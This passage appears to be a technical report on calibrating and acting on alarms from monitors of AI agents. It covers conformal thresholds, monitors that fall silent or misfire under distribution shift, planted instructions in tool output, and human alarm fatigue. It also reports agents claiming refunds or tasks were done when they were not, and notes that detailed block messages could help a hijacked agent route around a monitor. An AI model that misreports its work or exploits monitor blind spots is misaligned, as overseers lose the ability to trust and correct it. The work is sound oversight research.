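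The exact probabilities are unknown in practice. Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio with a separate classifier for each step, and errors in those estimates can invalidate the 1/α threshold. Their main method therefore takes a set of successful sessions, records the highest value of M in each, and uses these values to calibrate a threshold with a confidence bound, much as above.

They tested it on six datasets of mathematics problems and other questions. On one of these, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 40%, the method flagged 31% of successful sessions and caught 78% of failing ones. A threshold on the verifier's raw score caught 84% but flagged 60% of successful sessions. Calibrating the raw score with the same confidence bound kept false alarms to 12% but caught only 36% of failures. A permitted rate of 40% would be useless for the fleet, but the example shows that two monitors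 with the same guarantee on false alarms can differ greatly in how many failures they catch.

### Comparing the methods

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tests whether accumulating evidence works better than a single threshold on the raw score. It compares four monitors given the same scores and calibration data. Two use a single threshold, one with conformal calibration and the other with an upper confidence bound. The other two are versions of e-valuator, one with the 1/α threshold and one with a calibrated threshold.

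In the main experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Mistral model attempted mathematics problems while a separate model scored each step. Claude solved 90% of the problems and Mistral 26%. Two further experiments tested the detection of harmful output, one in conversations where people tried to provoke a model and the other in single responses. None of these tests involved an agent using tools, so they are evidence about the statistics more than about agent monitoring.

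Every monitor kept its false-alarm rate within the chosen limit except e-valuator with the 1/α threshold, which exceeded limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions. Estimation error is a likely cause, since Sadhuka and colleagues had seen a similar threshold fail on two of their own datasets.

Schirmer and colleagues also measured detection delay, the fraction of a sequence that the model completes before a correct alarm. On the mathematics problems, the single-threshold monitors raised correct alarms after about half the sequence, much earlier than e-valuator did. The calibrated version of e-valuator caught about as many wrong solutions as the single-threshold monitor with a confidence bound.

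Sadhuka and colleagues had found the opposite about speed. On problems from the same mathematics dataset, with a 30% limit, e-valuator stopped failing sessions after 5.5 steps on average, against at least 6.8 for its competitors. The studies used different models and verifiers and measured delay differently, which may explain the disagreement. Schirmer and colleagues' measure covers only the failures a monitor catches, so a monitor that misses the hard cases can look fast. For now there is little reason to assume that the more complicated test gives earlier warnings.

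The quality of the scores made a larger difference. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the separate scoring model with the probabilities Mistral assigned to its own words, the share of wrong solutions caught fell from over 90% to around 50% at a permitted false-alarm rate of about 30%. The method can limit missed detections instead of false alarms, but the false-alarm rate can then be high. Calibration chooses a point on the trade-off between the two errors but cannot improve the trade-off.

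### Monitors that stay silent

A monitor that never raises an alarm has a false-positive rate of zero, so it meets any limit on false alarms. Huang and colleagues found that calibration can produce such a monitor even when its scores are informative.

PrefixGuard predicts whether an agent is about to fail its task. Its main version is a small neural network that reads the session step by step and updates a risk score. Huang and colleagues also trained finite automata, which are simpler and easier to inspect. An automaton moves between a limited number of states as the session proceeds, and each state has a fixed risk score. The researchers trained 48 automata, one for each combination of four benchmarks, four limits on the number of states (from 8 to 64) and three random starting points.

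At a nominal false-alarm limit of 10%, 25 of the 48 automata raised no alert on any test session. These included all 12 trained on WebArena but none of those for τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. With up to 16 states, the τ²-Bench automata caught 83.7% of failing sessions on average and flagged 8.8% of successful ones.

The silence comes from having too few distinct scores. Huang and colleagues traced it in a related set of WebArena automata they had extracted from the neural network. Calibration allowed at most 12 of the 136 successful sessions above the threshold, but between 15 and 62 of them reached the state with the highest risk score, so any threshold low enough to raise an alarm would have broken the limit. Yet these automata kept 90% to 97% of the neural network's score for ranking risky moments above safe ones, so a ranking measure alone would not have revealed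 the problem.

The neural network gives almost every session a different score, so its threshold can fall between scores. When Huang and colleagues trained it to warn within three steps of the end, it caught between 51% of failing sessions (on WebArena) and nearly all (on τ²-Bench) before the final step. Many warnings came late. On WebArena, the average failing session had only 3.5% of its steps left after the first alert, counting missed sessions as zero.

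Gao found a similar problem in monitors that read a model's internal activations. The agent received planted instructions in a tool's output, and the monitor had to predict whether the agent would follow them. One version had an AUROC of 0.92 for single attempts, but with a threshold calibrated for a 5% false-alarm limit, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions at least once. In another experiment, Gao had only 23 harmless calibration groups, too few for even a 10% limit. The monitor therefore raised no alarms, and Gao reports this as an abstention instead of a false-positive rate of zero. That convention seems right, and any report that a monitor stayed within its false-alarm limit should also give its recall.

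### When new sessions differ from the calibration set

A calibrated threshold can also produce more false alarms than intended. In Gao's experiment with planted instructions, each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and a case counted as a false alarm if the monitor flagged any of the safe attempts. The main activation monitor's threshold should have kept false alarms to at most 10% of cases, with 95% confidence. On the test, it raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases, or 18.7%. Gao calculates that a result this high would occur only about 0.2% of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. The two sets contained different user tasks, which may be enough to explain the difference.

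A monitor can exceed its false-alarm limit by chance even when the assumption holds. PrefixGuard's neural network exceeded its 10% limit on τ²-Bench in all 18 runs, with average rates of 10.8% to 13.1% depending on how early it had to warn. But all 18 runs used the same data split, with 718 successful sessions for calibration and 718 for testing. Sampling alone gives the measured rate a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, so one unlucky split could account for much of the excess.

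Li gives a more extreme example from intrusion detection. The classifiers returned sets of possible labels, calibrated to contain the correct label with a chosen probability. When Li applied them to network traffic from a different dataset, the sets never contained the correct label in any of the 12 combinations tested, and most were empty. In some tests the classifier's single best guess was still right up to 78% of the time, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the failed guarantee. An agent's sessions can shift in a similar way when its model or tools change.

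Even when the assumption holds, the limit applies to harmless sessions on average. Long sessions give the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm, so they may exceed the limit while short ones stay well below it. A company that runs both kinds could calibrate the monitor separately for each, but it would then need enough sessions of each kind.

Huang and colleagues calibrate on successful sessions, which suits a monitor that predicts failure. A security monitor should also be calibrated on sessions in which the agent failed harmlessly, because otherwise the limit on false alarms does not cover those sessions. The company has to be sure that its calibration sessions are harmless. If the 12 highest-scoring sessions in the WebArena example were undetected attacks, they would account for all 12 sessions allowed above the threshold, and the monitor would then miss similar attacks that scored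 slightly lower.

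## What precision an alarm needs to be worth acting on

Calibration can keep a monitor's false alarms under a limit, but somebody still has to choose the limit. The precision an alarm needs depends on what the company does when one arrives. A response that has almost no downside can be worthwhile even if 99 in 100 alarms are false, while one that destroys a day's work may be justified only if most alarms are true.

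### Break-even precision

Let c be the cost of handling any alarm, such as a reviewer's time. Let d be the extra harm from a false alarm, such as legitimate work that the response interrupts, and let b be the loss that acting on a true alarm averts. If an alarm is true with probability q, acting on it is worthwhile on average when

qb − (1 − q)d − c > 0

Solving for q gives the break-even precision, at which the expected benefit of acting equals the expected cost:

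p = (c + d) / (b + d)

The fleet's monitor raises 1,079 alarms a day, of which 80 (7.4%) are true. Suppose a review costs $10 and a false alarm does no further harm. If a true alarm averts a loss of $1,000, the break-even precision is 1%, and the reviews cost $10,790 a day and avert $80,000 in losses. If a true alarm averts only $100, the break-even precision is 10%, and the company loses $2,790 a day by reviewing its alarms.

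Combining the break-even precision with Bayes' rule gives the highest false-positive rate that the company can tolerate:

f ≤ r × π / (1 − π) × (1 − p) / p

For the fleet, the highest false-positive rate at which alarms are still worth acting on is 7.9% when the break-even precision is 1%, 0.72% when it is 10%, and 0.08% when it is 50%. The monitor's actual rate of 1% is therefore well below the limit for the first purpose and far above the limit for the last.

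If handling an alarm costs more than the loss it averts, p is above 100%, and the company should ignore even alarms that it knows to be true. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) describes a less obvious case, in which an intrusion passes through stages and the defender can respond at each one. Even with perfect detectors, responding at the intermediate stages can be worse in the long run than only resetting the system occasionally, depending on how attacks progress and how well the responses work.

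### Four responses to the same alarm

The next table compares four ways a company might respond to an alarm. The costs are invented and assume that each harmful session would cause a loss of $1,000 if nobody intervened. Blocking one action prevents less of that loss than ending the session, because the agent may find another harmful route. Human review can also fail, because a person may wrongly approve a harmful action.

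| Response | c | d | b | Break-even precision | Average gain per alarm at 7.4% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log the alarm for later study | $0.01 | $0 | $20 | 0.05% | $1.47 |
| Block the action and let the agent retry | $0.05 | $1 | $700 | 0.15% | $51 |
| Ask a person | $10 | $0 | $900 | 1.1% | $57 |
| End the session | $0 | $100 | $1,000 | 9.1% | −$18 |

At the fleet's precision, the first three responses are better than doing nothing, and asking a person is best. Ending sessions would lose money.

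The break-even figure compares a response with doing nothing, but a company usually has other options. Ending the session breaks even when 9.1% of alarms are true, but it is the best of the four options only when more than 45% are true, because asking a person prevents nearly as much harm and destroys no work. Asking a person is better than an automatic block only when more than about 4.5% of alarms are true. A company can therefore set several thresholds on one score and use more disruptive responses for sessions that are more likely to be harmful.

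### Measured costs of needless blocking

Measurements of d are scarce. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured how often guards stop legitimate work in one common situation, when something changes after an agent reads a record but before it acts. For example, an agent might read that a data snapshot has passed validation and decide to promote it to active use. Promoting it is unsafe if the snapshot then fails a new validation, but still fine if someone only adds an audit note.

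The researchers compared three kinds of guard, none of them learned. One blocks the action if anything in the system has changed, and another blocks it only if the record involved has changed. The third checks a written list of conditions for the action, such as whether the snapshot is still valid. They ran 16 operations on a PostgreSQL database and forced changes to happen at the worst moment. Each guard was tested on 3,520 attempts. In about 1,600 of them a change made the action unsafe, and in about 1,600 others the change was harmless.

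| The guard blocks if | Harmless changes blocked | Precision of blocks | Attempts completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything has changed | 100% | 50% | 29% |
| The record has changed | 80% | 56% | 38% |
| A listed condition fails | 0% | 100% | 74% |

The precision column is calculated from the counts. All three guards stopped every unsafe write in this test. The second guard needlessly blocked 1,280 actions while stopping 1,600 unsafe ones, so it would be better than no guard if an unsafe write does more than 0.8 times as much harm as a needless block. That condition is easy to meet, but the third guard stopped the same number of unsafe writes without any needless blocks.

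However, the third guard protects only against the dangers on its lists. Zheng and colleagues tried five hazards missing from those lists, such as an expired approval, and it let all five through. The two cruder guards stopped three of them. That extra protection may justify some needless blocks, particularly where people cannot list the dangers in advance.

The even split between harmful and harmless changes is artificial. In a second experiment, other programs changed the records at random times. The guard that checks the record's version needlessly blocked 4.8% of all attempts when 10% of the changes were harmless, and 45.5% when 70% were. At the 70% share, agents completed 33.5% of attempts safely with this guard, against 77.8% with the list of conditions. The checks took less than a millisecond, so the burden of these guards comes almost entirely from d rather than c.

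The agent's response to a block affects b. In an experiment, four small open models were shown 1,839 blocks after which no retry was safe. The models retried 48.2% of the time when they were told only that the version had changed and were given a possibly outdated copy of the record. They retried 1.6% of the time when the notice named the failed condition and gave its current value.

These retries did no damage in the study because the guard stayed in place. A learned monitor with 80% recall, however, might miss the second attempt. If its errors on the two attempts were independent, about 9.6% of the harmful actions it blocked would succeed on the retry with the vague notice, and 0.3% with the specific one. Specific notices seem an easy way to make blocking more useful, although they could also help a hijacked agent get around the monitor.

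### The average alarm and the marginal alarm

A company can use average precision to judge whether acting on all of a monitor's alarms is better than having no monitor. But average precision is a poor guide for setting the threshold, because alarms that barely reach the threshold are less likely to be true than the average alarm.

Suppose a true alarm in the fleet averts $300 in harm, so that a $10 review breaks even at a precision of 3.3%. Precision across all alarms is 7.4%, but suppose it is 22% among the 279 highest-scoring alarms (60 true ones) and only 2.5% among the other 800 (20 true ones). Reviewing every alarm then gains $13,210 a day, while reviewing only the top 279 gains $15,210. The company should raise its threshold, even though it will then miss a quarter of the harmful sessions it used to catch.

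The best threshold is the score at which a session's probability of being harmful equals p. On the ROC curve, this corresponds to a particular slope. Lowering the threshold slightly adds Δr to recall and Δf to the false-positive rate. Per session, the extra true alarms gain πΔr(b − c) and the extra false ones cost (1 − π)Δf(c + d). The two are equal where

Δr / Δf = (1 − π) / π × (c + d) / (b − c)

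If each true alarm averts $300, alarms are worth reviewing only when the slope is at least 34. The 800 low-scoring alarms add 20 percentage points to recall and 0.78 points to the false-positive rate, a slope of 26, so they are not worth reviewing. If each true alarm averted $1,000, the required slope would be about 10 and they would be worth reviewing.

Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, applied this reasoning to network security, extending an analysis they had published in 2001. They let C be the cost of failing to respond to an intrusion divided by the cost of responding to a false alarm. Measured in units of one false alarm, the expected cost per session is

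(1 − π)f + Cπ(1 − r)

In the notation above, C is (b − c) / (c + d) and the break-even precision is 1 / (1 + C). They argue that companies should compare detectors by this expected cost instead of by the area under the ROC curve or the false-positive rate alone.

Their worked example resembles a detector from the 1998 DARPA evaluation, whose simulated traffic contained 43 intrusions in 660,000 sessions. The detector has five settings, ranging from 60% recall with a false-positive rate of 0.002% to 72% recall with a rate of 0.015%. With C at 500, the most sensitive setting is best. Its precision, by Bayes' rule, is only 24%, but that is far above the break-even precision of 0.2%.

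Missed intrusions make up 98% of the remaining expected cost in this example. Axelsson emphasized false positives, assuming a single officer who could respond to only a few alarms. If a company can handle all its alarms and a miss is expensive, recall can matter more than precision.

The best policy also depends on the base rate. According to Ulvila and Gaffney, the owner of this detector should ignore every alarm if fewer than about one session in 15 million is an intrusion. If more than 0.7% of sessions are intrusions, the owner should treat every session as an intrusion, whether or not it raises an alarm.

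Another option is to wait for more evidence. A second alarm about the same user would raise the probability of harm in the fleet from 7.4% to about 86% if the monitor's errors were independent. Repeated false alarms often share a cause, so the real increase may be much smaller. An attack can also finish while the company waits. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) derives the optimal waiting time. Because the optimal policy is hard to implement, the paper also proposes a simpler one with a shorter planning horizon. In simulations, the simpler policy did better than acting on the current probability of an intrusion or after a fixed number of alarms.

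### Working within a review budget

The calculations so far put no limit on the number of reviews the company could buy, but it often has a fixed number of reviewers, at least in the short run. If a review takes ten minutes, the fleet's 1,079 alarms need 180 hours of work a day, or more than 22 people on eight-hour shifts. A company with four reviewers can review 192 sessions a day. It should rank all sessions by score and review the top 192, regardless of the monitor's default threshold.

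This ranking works if every harmful session would do about the same damage. Otherwise the company should rank sessions by the expected loss that a review averts. It should review a session with a 5% chance of a $10,000 loss (an expected loss of $500) before one with a 40% chance of a $200 loss (an expected loss of $80).

Reviewers should still stop when a session's chance of being harmful falls below break-even precision, even if that happens at the 150th session. If the chance is far above break-even at the 192nd, the last session four reviewers can check in a day, the company has too few reviewers. Suppose the next 48 sessions each have a 5% chance of being harmful, and a true alarm averts $1,000 of harm. A fifth reviewer would then avert about $2,400 of harm a day for $480 of work.

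*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested two monitors under such budgets. Both were meant to detect false success, in which an agent reports that it has done something, such as issuing a refund, when the database shows that it has not. The test used 9,876 customer-service sessions from τ²-Bench, including 616 false successes. One monitor was a simple classifier based on the words in the record. The other was the best of 25 combinations of language-model judge and instructions.

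| Share of sessions reviewed | Classifier's recall | Judge's recall | Classifier's precision | Classifier's precision on the added sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 6% | 72% | 72% |
| 10% | 72% | 13% | 50% | 28% |
| 20% | 89% | 25% | 31% | 12% |

The last column is calculated from the one before it. Among every 100 sessions, the first five reviews find 3.6 false successes, the next five find 1.4, and the next ten find 1.2. A company with a break-even precision of 20% should therefore stop reviewing at around 10% of sessions, even though 31% of the sessions in the top 20% are false successes.

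Advani reports that the classifier finds four to eight times as many false successes as the judge for the same review effort. The comparison is flawed because the figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of sessions in the classifier's test but about 45% in the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect ranking could place only 22% of the false successes in the top tenth of sessions. Converting the judge's error rates to the 7% base rate still leaves the classifier finding roughly three to seven times as many, so the difference in base rates does not explain the result.

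A second problem, which probably matters more, is that the table likely overstates the classifier's advantage on new tasks. The classifier's figures in the table imply an AUROC of about 0.9, close to the 0.94 it achieved when the same tasks appeared in training and testing. On new tasks, its AUROC was 0.83, which is still clearly better than the best judge's 0.64.

The judges tended to favour agents that sounded confident. They gave much better scores to sessions whose closing message claimed success than to those whose message admitted failure, whatever had happened. The classifier had learned from labelled outcomes, so it could treat such claims as a warning sign. But it depends heavily on familiar vocabulary. When it was trained on airline sessions and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, its AUROC was only about 0.67. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain,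 a similar classifier reached between 0.79 and 0.83.

Advani recommends using the classifier only to select sessions for human review, because half its alarms are false at the 10% budget. That seems right if the alternative is to issue the missing refund automatically. But 50% precision would be ample for a quick automatic response, such as checking the database again before closing the case.

### Fixed precision requirements

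*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a monitor can predict, from early steps that each look defensible, that a task will end in an unethical act. It sets one standard for all monitors, calling a monitor informative if at least 70% of its alarms are true and it misses at most 25% of the harmful cases. It assumes that 8% of cases are harmful, a figure borrowed from the share of malicious requests people send to chatbots, and acknowledges this is only a proxy. None of the seven models in its main comparison meets both requirements, which the paper describes as lenient.

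The cost of errors can reverse this verdict. Among 1,000 cases, 80 of them harmful, Gemma 3 27B would catch about 69 and raise 197 alarms, for a precision of 35%. GPT-5.4 would catch about 55 and raise no false alarms. With a $10 review and $1,000 averted per true alarm, Gemma's alarms would be worth about $67,000 and GPT-5.4's about $55,000. Gemma is in fact the better monitor for any response with a break-even precision below about 9.5%, and GPT-5.4 is better above that. (This assumes that reviewers examine the last alarm as carefully as the first, which they may not.)

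Requiring 70% precision would make sense if responding to a false alarm did more than twice as much harm as responding to a true one prevents. That might be so if the response ends a long and valuable job to prevent a minor policy breach. The requirement is far too strict when the possible harm is serious and the response is a quick review.

Whether an alarm is worth acting on also depends on the assumed base rate. One of the Qwen models in *PreAct-Bench* has a precision of 89% if 8% of cases are harmful, but only 49% if 1% are, even though its ability and the consequences of its mistakes are the same. Results also vary by subject, and GPT-5.4 meets both requirements only on the academic tasks.

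### Losses that are hard to price

The least reliable number in these calculations is usually b. Ulvila and Gaffney observe that companies are reluctant to share cost data, and they recommend that each company work out its own costs. The costs they count include restoring the system and any errors it makes under an intruder's influence. For false alarms, they count the responder's time and the disruption to users.

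A company's records can be badly misleading if a few rare events cause most of the loss. Suppose that 9,999 in 10,000 true alarms avert a loss of $100 and one averts a loss of $10 million. The average loss averted is about $1,100, so a $10 review breaks even at a precision of 0.9%. But the fleet raises only 2,400 true alarms in a month, and there is a 79% chance that none of them averts a $10 million loss. The company would then probably estimate b at $100, calculate a break-even precision of 10%, and switch off a monitor that is worth far more than it costs.

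One way around this is to calculate how large b would have to be for the alarm to be worth acting on. Rearranging the formula gives b = (c + d) / q − d. For the fleet, with a $10 review and a precision of 7.4%, b would have to be $135. Staff may have no idea whether the average harmful session costs $1,000 or $50,000, but they can often judge whether it costs more than $135. However, the calculation uses average losses, so a company that could be bankrupted by a single disaster has reason to accept a lower precision than it implies.

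The best threshold may also not depend much on the cost ratio. In Ulvila and Gaffney's example, at the DARPA base rate, the most sensitive of the five settings is best for any cost ratio from about 38 to 55,000, so an estimate within a factor of ten would usually be good enough. A detector with more settings, or with a base rate near a point where the best setting changes, would need a better estimate.

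### Attackers who respond to the monitor

Attackers who know about a monitor may attack less often, or move to targets where it is weak, so the base rate may not stay fixed, as everything above assumes it does. *Assessing the Value of Detective Control in IT Security* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2002) models the problem as a game between a company and its potential attackers, and finds that installing a detector can increase the company's total losses.

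*Assessing the Value of Network Security Technologies* (Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu, 2007) gives a version that is easier to follow. An attacker gains μ from an intrusion but pays a penalty β if the company discovers it. The company can investigate any user at cost c and averts a loss of b if it finds an intrusion. Without a detector, the company investigates users at random, just often enough to make an attack barely worthwhile. Users attack just often enough to make an investigation barely worthwhile, so the share who attack is c/b. If an investigation costs $10 and finding an intrusion averts a $1,000 loss, that share is 1%.

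Now suppose the company installs a detector with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The result depends on how the attacker's gain relative to the penalty, μ/β, compares with the recall.

- If μ/β is below 80%, investigating some of the alarms is enough to deter attackers. Attacks fall until only 1% of alarms are true, at which point about 0.013% of users attack.
- If μ/β is above 80%, investigating every alarm is not enough. The company must also investigate some users who raised no alarm, but this is worthwhile only once 1% of those users are attackers. By then, about 4.8% of all users attack, nearly five times as many as without the detector.

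In the first case, precision settles at the break-even level however good the detector is, and a better detector reduces attacks instead of raising precision. Low precision could therefore mean that deterrence is working. In the second case, the company is worse off with the detector. The detector still helps it choose whom to investigate, but the increase in attacks costs more than the better targeting saves. The company cannot avoid this loss by ignoring the alarms, because each alarm is worth investigating once it arrives.

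The detector therefore has positive value in this model only if its recall is at least μ/β. The 2005 journal article *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* reaches a similar conclusion and adds that a company never loses from a detector configured optimally for its attackers. The company loses when it accepts a setting, such as the vendor's default, that catches too few attackers.

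Deterrence may not apply well to AI agents. Someone who plants instructions on a web page for agents to read may face almost no penalty when an attempt fails, so μ/β could exceed one. In the 2002 model by Cavusoglu and colleagues, dishonest users in that position always attack, and a detector either reduces the company's losses or leaves them unchanged. Penalties also don't change how often an agent makes honest mistakes. For both planted instructions and honest mistakes, a fixed base rate is a reasonable approximation, and the break-even formula applies unchanged.

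Researchers have disagreed about whether setting thresholds requires game theory. *Configuration of Detection Software* (2004) contrasts game theory with ordinary decision theory, which assumes that a company's choices do not affect what fraudsters do. *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory* (2007) replies that decision analysis can handle strategic opponents equally well in many settings. The choice of method probably matters less to a company than remembering that the base rate and recall it measured last month may change once attackers learn of its new threshold.

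Attackers can also choose among targets. In *Optimal Thresholds for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2016), Laszka, Abbas and colleagues assume that an attacker knows every monitor's miss rate and picks the set of systems with the highest expected undetected damage. Suppose an undetected attack costs a company $10,000 through its payments agent and $1,000 through its scheduling agent, and both monitors miss 5% of attacks. The attacker expects to cause $500 of damage through the payments agent and $50 through the scheduling agent. The company could reduce false alarms by letting the scheduling agent's monitor miss more attacks, and the two agents would become equally attractive targets only when that miss rate reached 50%.

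Laszka and colleagues prove that under optimal thresholds, every system belongs to at least one of the attacker's best sets of targets. If one did not, the company could relax that system's monitor without weakening security. Finding the attacker's best set is computationally hard when there are many systems, so the researchers search for good thresholds by repeated small adjustments. In numerical examples based on real intrusion-detection data, thresholds set jointly gave lower losses than a single threshold for all systems or a separately optimised threshold for each.

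## How people respond to frequent false alarms

Real reviewers are less consistent than the comparison of four responses to an alarm assumed. It assumed that asking a person averts $900 of a $1,000 loss, which means that reviewers stop nine in ten harmful actions however many false alarms they have already seen. If people act on a share a of true alarms, a monitor with recall r leads to action on a share r × a of harmful sessions. A more sensitive threshold can raise r while lowering a.

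Several things can lower a, and they need different remedies. People who have seen many false alarms may begin to ignore alarms (the cry-wolf effect, or alarm fatigue). People searching for something rare tend to miss it because it is rare, even without an alarm system (the low-prevalence effect). And people who must approve a long run of harmless requests may start approving by habit. A more precise monitor should reduce alarm fatigue, but it cannot help a user who has to approve every command, flagged or not.

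### Answering only some of the alarms

*Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995) reports an experiment in which 138 students worked on a demanding task while alarms went off. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students answered roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be true. This is a poor strategy if the alarms all look alike, because people should then answer every alarm if doing so is worthwhile on average, and none otherwise.

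Suppose the staff who handle the fleet's alarms behave this way, answering a random share of alarms equal to the monitor's precision. If T of the monitor's A alarms are true, its precision is T/A, and staff act on T × T/A = T²/A harmful sessions. Doubling the number of alarms therefore helps only if the number of true alarms rises by more than 41% (a factor of the square root of two). The fleet's monitor already has 80% recall, so its true alarms can rise by at most 25%, which is too little for doubling to help.

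The next table shows an invented lower threshold that doubles the fleet's alarms and raises recall to 90%.

| | Old threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms a day | 1,079 | 2,158 |
| True alarms | 80 | 90 |
| Precision | 7.4% | 4.2% |
| Harmful sessions acted on, if people answer a share equal to precision | 5.9 | 3.8 |
| Harmful sessions acted on, if four reviewers take 192 alarms in order of arrival | 14 | 8 |

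A test of the monitor alone would favour the lower threshold, but in both of the last two rows the company stops fewer harmful sessions. The reviewers in the bottom row have no fatigue and examine every alarm they reach with full attention, but they reach a smaller share of the true ones. Ranking alarms by score would avoid much of that loss, but it would not restore the attention of people who have stopped believing the alarms.

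The row based on matching is probably too pessimistic. It applies a result found when at least 25% of alarms were true to a case where only 4% to 7% are. It also assumes that people cannot tell true alarms from false ones without a full review.

When people can check an alarm for themselves, frequent false alarms may make them slower to respond rather than unresponsive. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students steer a drifting target with a joystick while watching a gauge for system failures. A failure occurred in 40 of the 80 main trials. One group had no aid, and a second had an aid that announced failures perfectly. The third group's aid caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms, while the fourth group's aid gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures.

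Students whose aid gave false alarms still reported 93% of the failures it announced, although only 56% of its alarms were true. However, they took 1.7 seconds to respond to a true alarm, while students with the perfect aid took 0.4 seconds and students who watched the gauge without an aid noticed failures in 0.9 seconds. The students who received false alarms were also less accurate overall than those with no aid. Dixon and colleagues infer that they were double-checking each alarm.

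The false alarms also changed what students did when the aid was silent. Its silence was always correct, so they could have ignored the gauge and concentrated on steering. Their steering was nevertheless worse than that of the students with a perfect aid, which suggests that they kept checking. Misses did not have the matching effect, since students with the aid that missed failures trusted its few alarms completely. (Other experiments have found that misses do reduce people's response to alarms slightly.)

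Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more damage than misses, but this may not hold for agent monitors. Students in the study read the gauge themselves and caught about 95% of the failures their aid missed, whereas nobody reads 100,000 agent sessions a day. Failures were also far more common in the study than attacks on agents are likely to be. Each group had about eight students, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

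### What security analysts mean by a false alarm

Security operations centres are teams that watch an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who work in them and interviewed 21, from seven centres. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently raise false positives and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts overwhelming. One interviewee said 99% were false positives but analysts "still have to look at them". Experiences varied widely, however. One respondent reported one real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, and another reported 50 in 200.

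The interviewees distinguished false alarms, where nothing relevant to security has happened, from what one of them called benign triggers, where a rule correctly matches legitimate activity. For example, a rule that detects outdated versions of Java is usually right, but many companies run them knowingly. By contrast, one customer set off a false alarm for a database attack whenever it sold a certain kind of table, because the product's name matched a database command. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that the 99% consisted mostly of benign triggers.

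Both kinds lower precision and take up a reviewer's time, but they need different fixes. The rule about tables needs rewriting, while the rule about Java needs information about which machines the company has decided to leave alone. Many false positives from agent monitors probably resemble the Java case. If a monitor flags the deletion of a database that the user wanted deleted, it has correctly detected the deletion but lacks the information that the user agreed to it.

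The distinction may also explain a disagreement between studies. *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) also used interviews with staff at operations centres. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, it found that analysts did not consider false positives a significant problem. An analyst who uses "false positive" only for a malfunctioning tool could say this and still close dozens of harmless alarms a day. Both studies rely on what people say about their work. Alahmadi and colleagues recruited through professional contacts, mostly in the UK, and did not measure how many true alarms analysts dismissed.

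Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, analysed 115 million network alerts recorded over four years by an operations centre that protects a supercomputing facility in Illinois. A presentation of the study by Yang (2024) lists 227 reports of true attacks there over two decades. Even if all 227 had fallen within the four years, there would have been about 500,000 alerts for each attack. This ratio does not show how often the alerts an analyst sees are real, because one attack can set off many alerts and software filters or groups alerts before people see them.

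Trust also depends on whether analysts can see why an alarm went off. Interviewees told Alahmadi and colleagues that commercial tools often give a one-sentence description and hide the logic behind it, so analysts have to work out the reason themselves. They had more respect for rules they had written themselves for a network they knew. Some analysts who monitor other companies' networks also forward doubtful alarms to the customer because they are afraid of missing something, which leaves the customer to check them.

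A correct alarm did not stop the 2013 breach at the American retailer Target. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that a newly installed detection tool found the attackers' malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to the company's operations centre in Minneapolis, which took no action. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but staff had switched that function off. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, most operations centres avoid automatic responses for the same reason, because experience with false alarms has led them to expect disruption.

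### Missing what is rare

Reviewers can also miss harm because it is rare, even if they still trust the alarms. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searched for targets in images somewhat like airport baggage scans. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in 100 did.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not measurably change. For a monitor, this would be a move to a stricter threshold on the same ROC curve. The average shift was large, about 1.8 standard deviations, but the true figure may be lower because small studies tended to report the biggest shifts.

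A stricter threshold can be right when harm becomes rarer, since the best threshold for a monitor also rises if the consequences of misses and false alarms stay the same. The danger is that people adjust their threshold to how often harm occurs and give too little weight to how much damage a miss would do.

The shift was larger when people were told after every image whether they were right, probably because nearly all the feedback confirmed that nothing was there. A reviewer who learns within minutes that each alarm was harmless receives much the same feedback.

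Most of the pooled experiments used targets that appeared in 2% to 5% of images, compared with the fleet's 0.1%. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study with much rarer targets, in which players of a game looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The researchers suggest that searchers give low priority to each kind of target that seldom appears. A reviewer of agent sessions might likewise become good at recognising careless deletions but still overlook a rare theft of data.

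Some of these misses happen because people press the wrong button. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, asked 20 people to look for tools among pictures of other objects, and let half of them press a key to reverse their previous answer. Without the key, the miss rate rose from 10% to 31% as the share of images with a tool fell from 50% to 2%. With the key, the corresponding rates were 4% and 10%, and the study found no reliable effect of rarity. Many people had evidently seen the tool just after pressing the wrong button.

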